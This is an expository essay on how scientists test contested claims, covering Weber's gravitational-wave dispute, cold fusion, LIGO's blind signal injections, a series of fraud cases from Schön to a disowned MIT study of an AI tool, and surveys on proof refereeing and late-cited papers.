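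David Douglass of the University of Rochester had discovered an error in Weber's program. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If a pulse from one detector fell in the first or last interval of a record, the program matched it with the next pulse from the other detector, however much later that came. This error had produced nearly all the coincidences on one four-day tape.

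Weber had also told colleagues about an excess of coincidences between his detector and Douglass's. His group had assumed that both laboratories used the same clock time, but one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the matching pulses were four hours apart. Like Blondlot's colleagues, who reported seeing the effect without the prism in place, Weber's group had found an excess that no shared signal could have caused.

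Garwin also suspected that Weber's group chose thresholds that gave good results. Garwin's colleague James Levine showed how much this could matter by replacing the detector data with two streams of random numbers. He divided them into 40 segments and picked the best of nine combinations of thresholds for each. He found 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations. Without such selection, chance would produce an excess that large about once in a billion experiments.

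Weber denied choosing thresholds in this way. He had corrected the programming error within a week, and said that two of the laboratories that reanalyzed the tape had made larger errors. He reported in *More on gravity waves*, a November 1975 exchange in Physics Today, that the corrected tape still had an excess of 5.7 standard deviations. By then almost no other physicist believed him, but he defended his results until he died in 2000.

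### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute over Weber's results as it happened and drew from it a general argument that he called the experimenters' regress. Suppose a physicist wants to know whether strong gravitational waves reach the Earth. She needs a good detector, and the obvious way to test one is to see whether it gives the right result. The right result is pulses if the waves reach the Earth and no pulses if they don't. So she can't judge the detector without already knowing whether the waves reach the Earth, which is what she needed the detector to find out.

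Most experiments avoid this circle because everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins also studied a physicist who had great trouble copying a powerful laser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins as saying that nobody doubted whether such a laser was working, because it could vaporize concrete. Gravitational-wave detectors had no equally obvious test.

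The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists did have a test: calibration. Weber's critics gave their detectors small pushes of known energy and checked whether the pulses showed up in the data. At IBM, Levine and Garwin put in 100 pulses at random times, and their usual program found 98 of them without any information about their timing. Franklin writes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Nautilus) that Weber's own method of analysis could not find such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. The critics had also exchanged data and programs, and had tried Weber's method on their own data without finding an effect. Franklin concludes in *Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that physicists made a reasoned judgment, although they followed no formal rule. By his account, Collins holds instead that negotiation ended the dispute and that the scientists'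 careers and interests influenced it.

Collins answers that calibration did not have to settle the dispute, because one can question whether an electrical push on a cylinder resembles a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim longer by rejecting the calibration. Collins also says he never called the critics irrational or claimed that replication was impossible. Weber did argue in 1975 that real pulses were longer than Garwin assumed and that his own method suited them better. Franklin replies that the critics also searched for long pulses, but he concedes that this case is unusual, because in most experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal is a fair substitute for a real one.

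Collins is right that calibration always depends on an assumption about what the real signal is like. But the programming error, the mistake about the clocks and the random numbers showed, without any such assumption, that Weber's analysis could produce coincidences in the absence of waves. This was enough to discredit his evidence, though only the other detectors could show that there were no waves.

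Collins's account fits the end of the dispute better. In 1976 Weber published a detailed defense, including evidence that the excess he reported did not depend on the choice of threshold. According to Franklin, nobody tried to answer it. Physicists had made up their minds about Weber's claims about gravitational waves and no longer thought them worth checking.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. They said the jar gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei must be fusing.

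Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment, as they had rushed to build Weber's detectors. The equipment was far cheaper, but Fleischmann and Pons's first paper left out important details, and some groups worked from faxed copies and pictures in the news.

Physicists could check Fleischmann and Pons's claim of fusion by looking for neutrons instead of measuring heat. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron and helium-3 about half the time, and tritium and a proton the rest of the time. The average reaction releases about 3.65 million electron volts, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion reactions a second. Those reactions should produce more than 800 billion neutrons a second, a deadly dose for anyone near the jar. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second. Even that figure was doubtful, because physicists at MIT found that the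 gamma-ray peak it was based on had the wrong shape to come from neutrons.

The heat was harder to judge. Some of the electrical energy goes into splitting the water and leaves the cell with the gases, unless they recombine inside. In a cell running at 5 volts, an experimenter who wrongly assumed that all the gas escaped could overestimate the heat from other sources by more than 40 percent of the heat the cell should give off. A natural control was to run the same cell with ordinary water, which should not produce detectable fusion, but Fleischmann and Pons had not published one. Asked about it at a meeting of chemists in April, Pons said that ordinary water was not necessarily a good baseline.

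Several laboratories announced confirmations and then withdrew them, including Georgia Tech, where researchers found that their neutron detector was responding to heat. On 1 May Nathan Lewis of Caltech told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that his team had found no extra heat and no fusion products. He suggested that Fleischmann and Pons had not stirred their cells, so a thermometer in one spot could give a misleading reading. They replied that the bubbles mixed the liquid well enough. Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann had advised, also found nothing. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive, months after most physicists had reached the same view.

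Supporters argued that the failed repeats had used the wrong palladium or had not run long enough, and that the lack of neutrons was a sign of an unknown kind of fusion. Collins's regress applies to these replies too, because nobody could define a correct repeat except as one that produced heat. But every reply made the claim harder to test, and supporters never found a recipe that skeptics could use to get the same result. A team funded by Google tried again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion.

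### LIGO's secret signal

By 2010 physicists were searching for gravitational waves with LIGO, a pair of detectors in Louisiana and Washington state that each use lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms. LIGO's scientists knew what had happened to Weber, and had agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add false signals to the data by moving the detectors' mirrors as a wave would. These colleagues might add one signal, several or none, and would keep a record of what they had added in a sealed envelope.

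On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal that looked like two dense stars or black holes spiraling together. The analysts did not know whether it was real. One of them, in Nautilus, compares the work to bidding on a $100 million painting that might be a forgery. According to LIGO (2017), this uncertainty was useful because it gave everyone a reason to doubt their own opinion, whether they hoped for a Nobel Prize or thought the signal was a fake.

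The teams asked astronomers to look for a flash with their telescopes and checked the instruments for faults. By comparing the data with the signal shapes that theory predicts, they estimated that noise would imitate the signal only once in 7,000 years. According to slides by Hayama (2011), a more general search for bursts of any shape gave a rate of about once in three years, too often to meet its threshold of once in eight years.

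After six months the collaboration had written a paper, and its members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting of 300 people in California, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted. LIGO reports that the analysts had found the right event but had put it in the wrong part of the sky and had inferred two black holes instead of a black hole and a neutron star. Within hours they traced both mistakes to two errors in the old software used to plant the signal.

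The exercise tested the whole process from the first alert to the vote, including decisions that equipment tests could not cover. It mainly tested for false rejection, because the data contained a signal. One success isn't enough to show how often LIGO would miss such a signal, and the exercise provided little evidence about unexpected kinds of signal.

On 14 September 2015 the improved detectors recorded another strong signal. Marquez's *Certainty is a contact sport* reproduces an account of the days that followed. The people in charge of false signals swore they had not planted it, and Marco Drago, who noticed it first, thought their denials might be part of the test. David Reitze, one of the four people in charge, worried that somebody had faked it maliciously. The team found no sign of tampering, and calculated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 200,000 years. It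 announced the discovery in February 2016. The wave changed the length of the detectors' arms by about one part in 10²¹, roughly 100,000 times less than Weber's cylinders could register.

### Testing people with known answers

Wood, Levine and Garwin, and the LIGO team all tested a person or program with a case whose answer the tester knew and the claimant did not. A tester can do this without having the claimed ability. Wood, for example, could not see N-rays, but he knew whether the prism was there. Experimenters have since tested journal referees in a similar way, by planting errors in manuscripts.

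The tester needs to know how people can fool themselves or others. Scientific American's *In Matters of Scientific Debate, Follow the Houdini Rule* describes a committee in the 1920s that seemed ready to give a prize to a Boston medium called Margery. The members included a physicist and a psychologist, but it was the magician Harry Houdini who recognized her tricks. Wood also investigated her.

A good test includes both cases with a signal and cases without one. A detector that always reports a signal would pass any test made up only of real signals, and one that never reports a signal would pass Wood's prism test. Measuring an error rate also takes many cases, so Levine and Garwin's 100 pulses give a better measure of their program's reliability than a single envelope can give of LIGO's.

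The known cases must also resemble the unknown ones, which is the hardest condition to meet when nobody has seen a real example. No one can make a gravitational wave strong enough to test a detector, so the LIGO team had to imitate one by moving the detector's mirrors, and rely on Einstein's theory for the pattern a real wave would produce.

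## Case histories of celebrated frauds

Blondlot and Weber believed what they reported, so their critics could learn a lot by testing them. A scientist who invents data is harder to deal with because he can supply whatever evidence a reviewer asks for, and an invented measurement can look just like a real one on paper.

### Schön's transistors

Jan Hendrik Schön came to Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1998 from the University of Konstanz in Germany. He worked with Bertram Batlogg, an eminent physicist, and Christian Kloc, who grew exceptionally pure crystals of organic molecules. Schön made the crystals into field-effect transistors. In these devices a thin insulating layer separates the crystal from a metal electrode called the gate, and a voltage on the gate draws electric charge to the crystal's surface. The number of charges per unit area is

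n = κε₀E/e

where E is the electric field across the insulator, κ depends on the insulating material, and ε₀ and e are constants of nature. The insulator breaks down if E is too large, and this limits n. Natelson (2018), in *Looking back on the Schön affair*, calculates that silicon dioxide, a standard insulator, allows about 2 × 10¹³ charges per square centimeter at best. Schön reported more than ten times as many. He credited a layer of aluminum oxide that he made on a machine at his old university.

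Schön reported that so much charge turned crystals that normally conduct poorly into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He also announced a laser made from an organic crystal and a transistor whose working part was a single molecule. *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) reports that by 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days.

Physicists had good reasons to take the work seriously. In 1991, chemists had made carbon-60 crystals superconduct by adding about three electrons per molecule, so it was plausible that a gate could do the same. Batlogg's name was on many of the papers, and Bell Labs had an outstanding reputation. Salon's *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002) estimated that about 100 groups were working on Schön's results, and none could reproduce the most important ones.

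Many physicists who failed to repeat Schön's results blamed themselves. Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* (2002) observed that people took the failures as evidence of how good Kloc's crystals were and how skilled Schön was. Arthur Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Schön had "magic hands." The experimenters' regress helped Schön because nobody else could make the aluminum oxide layer, so nobody could say that a repeat had been done properly.

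Some specialists did have doubts. Douglas Natelson had worked alongside Schön at Bell Labs before moving to Rice University. When he read the papers on molecular transistors in late 2001, he thought the devices would short-circuit and that the gate could not control the current as described. He raised this with a respected theorist, who was not worried. Natelson met this reaction often enough to name it the "But he's a genius" phenomenon. Teun Klapwijk of Delft University of Technology told Salon that he had objected to one of Schön's papers as a referee, but the journal published it.

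Bell Labs was supposed to have a colleague read each paper before it went to a journal. Schön claimed to have seen the quantum Hall effect, a delicate phenomenon that occurs only in very clean materials. One of the world's leading experimenters on the effect worked in the same building, yet he learned of the paper only when it was published. The parent company was in financial trouble at the time, and Batlogg was often away before he left for Zurich in 2000.

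### Identical noise

In the spring of 2002, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo of Bell Labs were trying to patent a gentler way of attaching electrodes to molecules. They looked up Schön's papers to show how their method differed, and noticed the same plot in two papers about different materials. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that even the noise in the two curves matched, "down to each supposedly random wiggle."

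Two experiments may well give the same general curve, but with different noise. If each of 20 points is equally likely to fall above or below a smooth curve, the chance that a second experiment repeats the whole pattern is about one in a million.

Researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn of Princeton University that two of Jan Hendrik Schön's graphs contained identical noise. She and Paul McEuen of Cornell University compared more of his graphs, and McEuen found a third copy of the noise in a paper on another material. They soon found suspicious figures in six papers. Schön said he had mistakenly sent a journal the wrong graph, which might have explained one duplicate but hardly all of them.

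Natelson and a student had by then spent nearly a year working on polythiophene, a plastic that Schön claimed to have made superconducting. After hearing the news, Natelson looked at Schön's paper again and saw that two curves in one figure were the same curve, with one copy moved down and a superconducting transition added. He had never noticed this before, although he had studied the paper closely enough to plan experiments from it.

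### The Beasley committee

In late May 2002, Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to investigate possible misconduct by Schön. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations drawn from complaints about 25 papers. They found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. They considered six others troubling but without compelling evidence of misconduct, and found that the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication.

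The committee investigating Schön could not examine his raw data. He had deleted nearly all of it, supposedly because his computer was short of memory. He had kept no proper laboratory records, and every working device had been damaged or thrown away. The machine in Konstanz no longer made exceptional insulating layers. But drafts of the papers still contained the numbers behind the graphs. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes the committee's findings on polythiophene. One curve, divided by 3.96, matched another at every point but one. Another data set was so precise that it would have required about 5,000 measurements. Part of a third came from a mathematical formula, which Schön said he had used because "a smoother curve would look much better."

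Schön insisted that he had seen the effects he reported. Beasley and colleagues had no data, devices or witnesses to check this against, so they did not rule on whether the effects existed, but they were still able to establish that he had faked the evidence.

The committee cleared all 20 coauthors of misconduct. None of them had witnessed any of the most important results, and the committee found no accepted standard for deciding whether they should have. It did not consider every coauthor responsible for everything in a paper, so it judged each person by expertise, seniority and part in the work. It concluded that the coauthors had mostly met their responsibilities but left one case open.

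Batlogg's responsibility remained an open question. He had acted once people brought him explicit concerns, but the committee wondered whether such extraordinary results had called for more than the usual checks. Batlogg told a German magazine that a passenger is not to blame if the driver runs a red light. His critics had the better argument, because he had lectured on the results around the world and was the only senior physicist in a position to ask Schön to make a device in front of him. Kloc, by contrast, supplied crystals to many groups and could not watch them all.

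Bell Labs fired Schön in September 2002. His most spectacular claims had lasted a little over two years.

### Piltdown

In December 1912 Charles Dawson, a lawyer who collected fossils, and Arthur Smith Woodward of the British Museum presented pieces of a skull and jaw from a gravel pit at Piltdown in Sussex. The skull looked human and the jaw looked like an ape's, but the molars had the flat wear of human teeth. Many British anatomists expected early humans to have had large brains and apelike jaws. The gravel also contained fossils of extinct animals, which suggested the bones were very old.

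The anatomist David Waterston argued in 1913 that the Piltdown jaw came from an ape. Nobody could check whether it fitted the skull because the joint had broken off. Dawson then reported similar fragments from a second site, and many doubters accepted that the jaw and skull belonged together, since it seemed incredible that an ape's jaw had ended up beside a human skull twice by chance. Fossils found later in Africa and China showed the opposite combination, small brains with more human teeth, and researchers increasingly treated Piltdown as an unexplained exception.

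Buried bones absorb fluorine from groundwater, so bones that have lain in the same gravel for the same time should contain similar amounts. In 1949 Kenneth Oakley found too little fluorine in the Piltdown bones for them to be very old. This implied that an ape had lived in Sussex in recent times, which was hard to explain. In 1953 Joseph Weiner realized that forgery would explain the bones. Better tests showed that the jaw was younger than the skull. Weiner, Oakley and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark also found file marks on the teeth and artificial stain on the bones. The skull was medieval and the jaw came from an orangutan.

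Exposing the fraud took 41 years, partly because the museum gave most visitors only plaster casts, which cannot be tested for fluorine. But Le Gros Clark thought the file marks were obvious once someone looked for them.

### Element 118

In June 1999 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that it had made element 118 by firing krypton at lead. The evidence was three chains of radioactive decay. A theorist had predicted that this reaction would work unusually well. Victor Ninov, who analyzed the data, had helped discover three elements in Germany and was the only team member who knew the analysis program well.

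Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan could not repeat the result, and neither could Berkeley in 2000. When Ninov reported another decay chain in 2001, his colleagues looked for it on the original data tapes and could not find it. They then checked the 1999 tapes and could not find the three chains reported that year either. The team withdrew its claim in July 2001, about two years after announcing it. Berkeley fired Ninov the following year, though he denied inventing any data.

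The paper had 15 authors. An investigating committee found it incredible that none of the others had traced the three events back to the tapes. Doing so required a program and some patience, but no new experiment.

### Hwang's stem cells

Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported in *Science* in 2004 that he had cloned a human embryo and grown stem cells from it. In 2005 he reported 11 more stem cell lines, each matched to a patient. Such cells might one day replace damaged tissue without provoking the patient's immune system. Hwang was a national hero in South Korea, with an experienced American coauthor and a large team highly skilled at handling eggs. In the summer of 2005 he also announced a cloned dog, which turned out to be genuine.

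A former member of Hwang's team tipped off a television program, which arranged DNA tests that cast doubt on the cells. Much of the public sided with Hwang, and advertisers withdrew from the program. In December 2005, an anonymous user of a website for young Korean biologists pointed out that several photographs in the 2005 paper, supposedly of different cell lines, were the same. Other users found duplicates among the DNA profiles.

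Seoul National University then did its own DNA tests. Cells cloned from a patient must have the patient's DNA, and none of the lines did. The profiles in the paper had matched perfectly because the team had split samples of the patients' own cells in two and labeled one half of each as stem cells. *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006, about eight months after the second appeared and nearly two years after the first.

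### Dias's superconductors

Known superconductors work only when they are cold. In October 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen superconducted at 288 kelvin, about 15°C. The pressure was 260 gigapascals, or 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure, according to Physics World. Other groups had already made hydrogen compounds superconduct at only slightly lower temperatures, so this looked like the next step. *Nature*'s reputation also made the claim more believable, according to *This has got to be bullshit*, an essay by an early doubter.

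Jorge Hirsch of the University of California, San Diego, spent more than a year asking for the data behind one set of magnetic measurements. Dias replied, "Hirsch is a troll" (van Kampen 2022). When the authors released the data, Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva found that part of the signal was a smooth curve plus a series of jumps, all whole multiples of the same tiny voltage. The authors said they had obtained the signal by subtracting a measured background from a measurement, which should not produce such a pattern. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 over its authors' objections.

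Six months later *Nature* published a second paper from Dias's group, which claimed superconductivity at room temperature and a far lower pressure in a compound of lutetium, nitrogen and hydrogen. By then skeptics were reading everything he had written. James Hamlin of the University of Florida, whose inquiries *Superconductivity scandal* (Garisto, 2024) covers at length, noticed that a curve in a 2021 paper closely matched one for a different material in Dias's doctoral thesis. Jewish World Review reports that all ten authors except Dias agreed to retract the 2021 paper. According to Scientific American's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature Superconductor Study*, *Nature* retracted the lutetium paper too, in November 2023, after eight of its authors requested the retraction.

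Rochester had looked into complaints about Dias three times without finding misconduct. In a fourth investigation, physicists from outside the university examined the laboratory's original files. More than three years after the first paper, they concluded that Dias had fabricated and falsified data, plagiarized, and misled his coauthors. Nature's *How a physicist faked his blockbuster superconductivity claims* summarizes their 124-page report.

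### A study of AI that MIT disowned

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper in November 2024 about an experiment at an unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and those who had it supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, with the best scientists gaining the most.

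Two leading MIT economists praised the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called it fantastic, and David Autor said he was floored. Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, point out that the findings supported neither Autor's hope that AI would narrow gaps between workers nor Acemoglu's doubt that it would make them much more productive. The results seemed untidy, as real results often are. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited the paper.

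Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025. He could think of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Later that month one of them, Corning, complained that someone had registered an internet domain combining its name with the word "research." A United Nations agency found that the person was apparently Toner-Rodgers.

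MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (MIT Economics, *Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan had in mind, deny running the experiment or giving Toner-Rodgers data.

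A materials scientist who read the paper after MIT's announcement found many other reasons to doubt it. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* objects that the paper scored the novelty of metals, polymers and biological materials on a single scale without explaining how, and that the resulting graph looked suspiciously like one in a study of drugs that the paper cited. The economists who had praised the paper lacked the expertise to notice these problems.

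### Why small traces were enough

None of the people who exposed these frauds had to be able to do what the claimant said he had done. About 100 laboratories worked on Schön's claims for two years without settling them, while two physicists made a strong case against him in one night with copies of his graphs. Anyone can see that two photographs are the same, even without the years of training it takes to clone a human cell. Some other signs of fraud took more knowledge to recognize. Oakley needed chemistry, and Hirsch and van der Marel needed to understand the kind of measurement they were checking.

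Traces are informative because real data, records and specimens share a history and so agree with one another in many details. A forger has to create that agreement deliberately, and may not know all the ways someone could check it.

Duplicated data leave less room for excuses than a failed repeat or a theoretical objection. Science 2.0's *Jan Hendrik Schön World Class Physics Fraud Gets Last Laugh* quotes the journalist Eugenie Reich, who wrote a book on the case, as saying that it was the duplicated data that turned a couple of researchers into whistle-blowers. The failed repeats also helped by giving people a reason to look at the graphs again.

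### Would a careful forger have escaped?

Schön could have generated fresh noise for every graph on a computer in a few minutes, and Hwang's team could have taken more photographs. Perhaps scientists catch only the careless frauds, and looking for traces seems effective because frauds that leave none remain unknown.

Univers' *Levelt* (2012) reports that investigators found fraud in 55 publications by the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel. They confirmed it in work dating back to 2004 and strongly suspected it in work from as early as 1996. He was exposed only in 2011, when three junior researchers reported him. His claims were modest and plausible enough that nobody had an urgent reason to test them.

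Journals can help a forger become more careful. Reich argues that referees' questions gave Schön opportunities to fabricate more data. Toner-Rodgers's paper marked an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 as significant at the 1 percent level, but the ratio of the two is 1.86, and that level requires about 2.58. A referee who noticed would probably have assumed it was a slip and asked him to correct it, which would have made the paper more convincing.

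Better forgery would not have saved Schön's claims for long. Leo Kouwenhoven of Delft told Delta, in *Finally, We've Caught Hendrik*, that physicists had never widely accepted the results because they were still waiting for someone to reproduce them. Schön might have kept his job if his graphs had been perfect, but the field would probably have lost interest in his devices. Similarly, no amount of care in 1912 could have protected the Piltdown forger from a test that nobody had yet developed.

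Forgers are most likely to escape detection when the result they fake turns out to be true. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, suggested to Physics Today that someone might fake a spectacular result believing it was true, hoping to get the credit when others confirmed it. Element 118 does exist, and a team in Russia reported making it by a different reaction in 2006. If Ninov had invented decay chains with the right energies, later experiments would have seemed to confirm his discovery. The objection is therefore strong for modest or lucky frauds but weak for spectacular false ones, because other scientists will try to use those results.

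### Reforms and what they require

In November 2002 the American Physical Society adopted guidelines that make some coauthors responsible for a whole paper, including those who vouch for the critical data, present the main findings or lead junior colleagues. A coauthor who contributed only a crystal has more limited responsibility. Under these guidelines Batlogg would have had to answer for Schön's data. Natelson doubts whether they would have changed what happened. They depend on senior scientists spending time in the laboratory when they would rather trust a gifted colleague.

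Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer files and to post manuscripts internally for comment before sending them to a journal. Internal posting would have shown Schön's paper on the quantum Hall effect to the expert in his building. After the Hwang affair, *Science* began screening images for manipulation, and an outside panel recommended closer scrutiny of high-risk papers. The Scientist's *Panel recommends changes at Science* reports that *Science*'s editor also expected to ask authors to state what each had done. At MIT, economists have discussed examining the raw data behind students' papers.

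Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, thought that referees should not look for fraud. He told Physics Today that they must assume good faith, and that screening every paper would greatly damage science. This is a good argument against treating every author as a suspect, but not against routine checks of everyone. Comparing images or confirming that events appear on the original tape does not single anyone out, and it also catches honest mistakes. Such checks do require authors to keep their raw data and let somebody else see it, and a forger may invent the raw data too.

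Investigators need the same access, as well as some independence from the accused. Rochester found misconduct only after it gave outside physicists the original files. *Superconductivity researcher found to have committed misconduct* (2024) notes that universities generally keep investigation reports secret, and the one on Dias became public only because *Nature*'s reporters found it among court documents. MIT cited student privacy and has never explained what was wrong with Toner-Rodgers's data. Other economists had accepted the earlier praise for his work on trust, and they have had to accept MIT's verdict the same way.

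## What surveys and citation records show

Historians chose the cases of Schön and Mendel partly because they were dramatic. Surveys and citation records also cover large numbers of ordinary papers. But surveys record what people say they do, and citation records count how often people cite a paper, so neither directly measures whether reviewers judged correctly.

### How often referees check every line

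Nobody has measured how often the referees of mathematics papers check every line, but journal editors have given estimates. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports a survey sent to 27 editors, 13 of whom replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about proofs, five thought that checking some was enough and six thought that a referee should check all of them in detail, though one of the six admitted to being happy with a referee who checked some. On average, the editors guessed that 52.3 percent of referees did a good job of checking correctness. That figure is rough, because few editors replied and they see a referee's report but not the work behind it.

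For a larger study, Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about 100 detailed referee reports (*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, 2023). Most papers have a single referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours on the paper. Referees usually look for the parts they expect to be difficult and skip what seems routine, rather than reading line by line. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier work on the problem that the main step had to be there.

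Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they reach a step they cannot follow and ask the author to explain it, as Katz did with Wiles. Usually the author can, but occasionally the author fails to convince the referee and neither can prove the other wrong. The abc dispute is a famous case, and similar disagreements happen in private.

Voevodsky concluded from his own mistakes that mathematicians seldom check a trusted author's work in detail, and Greiffenhagen's interviews with editors support this. The editors said that referees read well-known authors less carefully, but trust them only in subjects where those authors have a good record. The interviews mostly concerned highly ranked journals. Several editors thought lower-ranked journals did hardly any refereeing, so the average paper may get less attention than these accounts suggest.

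Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

Here a is the share of papers on which two referees agree and e is the share expected by chance. If they would agree on half the papers by chance and in fact agree on three quarters, κ is 0.5. The study's version also gives partial credit for near agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two conferences in information science. But the referees were recommending acceptance or rejection, which also depends on whether a paper is interesting, and they can agree on a paper even if both skipped the same faulty lemma.

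### Readers after publication

Most readers do not recheck a proof once a journal has published it. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments. The mathematicians said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. Seventy-two percent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because it had appeared in an academic journal.

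*Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs* (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) points out that more than half of those 118 people had never refereed a paper. Dreher and Heinze surveyed a different group, 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany. Full professors relied on journals less than postdocs did. People who had refereed at least three times relied on them less than those who had never refereed, although there were only seven people in the latter group. A minority accepted no evidence except their own step-by-step check.

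Mathematicians may not describe their own reading habits accurately. In the American survey, 92 percent agreed that they often skim a proof before reading it closely, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) tracked experts' eye movements and found no evidence of skimming. Mathematicians' accounts of how carefully they check proofs could be equally unreliable.

Many mathematicians want several experts to say they have checked a proof before they use its result. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, defend this policy, arguing that experts with different backgrounds check in different ways. If each of three experts has an even chance of missing an error, and their chances are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if they all check the same key steps, as Greiffenhagen's referees tend to, they may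 all miss an error in a routine passage.

Greiffenhagen's interviewees trusted the community to find mistakes in any paper that mattered, because others would use it. But Walter's false step in the classification of finite simple groups survived 40 years of use, which gives reason to doubt this.

### Sleeping beauties

Citation researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if others ignore it for years and then cite it heavily. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly a paper fits this description. They draw a straight line from the paper's citation count in its year of publication to its count in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtract the actual count from the height of the line and divide the result by the actual count, or by 1 if there were no citations. The sum of these results is the "beauty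 coefficient" B.

Suppose a paper has no citations until its fourth year, when it gets eight:

| Years since publication | Citations | Height of line | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

B is 12. If the paper had received two citations in the third year, that year's contribution would have been (6 − 2)/2 = 2, and B would have been 8. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. If the same eight citations had come after 40 years without citations, B would have been 156.

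Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers, published over more than a century, that had at least one citation. The values formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, and they concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. Anthony van Raan had set stricter conditions in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). Of 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited in their first five years, only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reported that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years became sleeping beauties.

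These results are compatible, because mild delays are common and extreme ones are rare. Van Raan's count also supports Polanyi's argument that scientists cannot investigate everything they ignore. To find those 52 papers early, a physicist would have had to read about 19,000 uncited ones for each. Like the case histories, the count leaves out correct papers that nobody revived.

The extreme cases look quite different from the case histories of rejected discoveries. The paper with the highest B is Herbert Freundlich's 1906 study of how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which "awoke" in 2002. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide awoke in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene and chemists needed a way to make it in bulk. The list also includes Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on whether quantum mechanics is complete. Physicists had noticed that paper,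 since Niels Bohr published a reply within months.

For about 80 percent of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Many of these papers probably drew little attention at first because no one needed them yet, not because their first readers misjudged them. Ke and colleagues add that a premature topic may fail to attract attention even when its authors are already famous. That fits Stent's explanation better than Barber's emphasis on authors' low standing.

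### Novel papers and rejected manuscripts

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether science is biased against unusual work. They examined 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Combinations of journals from distant fields got more weight. About 11 percent of the papers were novel by this measure.

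Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of being among the top 1 percent by citations in their field and year than comparable papers that were not novel. That would raise a 1 percent chance to about 1.4 percent. This success came late, and shortly after publication novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals and were riskier, because their citation counts varied more.

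This is evidence that short-term citation counts undervalue unusual work, but the measure of novelty is crude. A paper that overturned a theory while citing only the usual journals of its field would not count as novel. Novel papers may also gather citations slowly at first because readers in distant fields take time to find them, rather than because anyone resists them.

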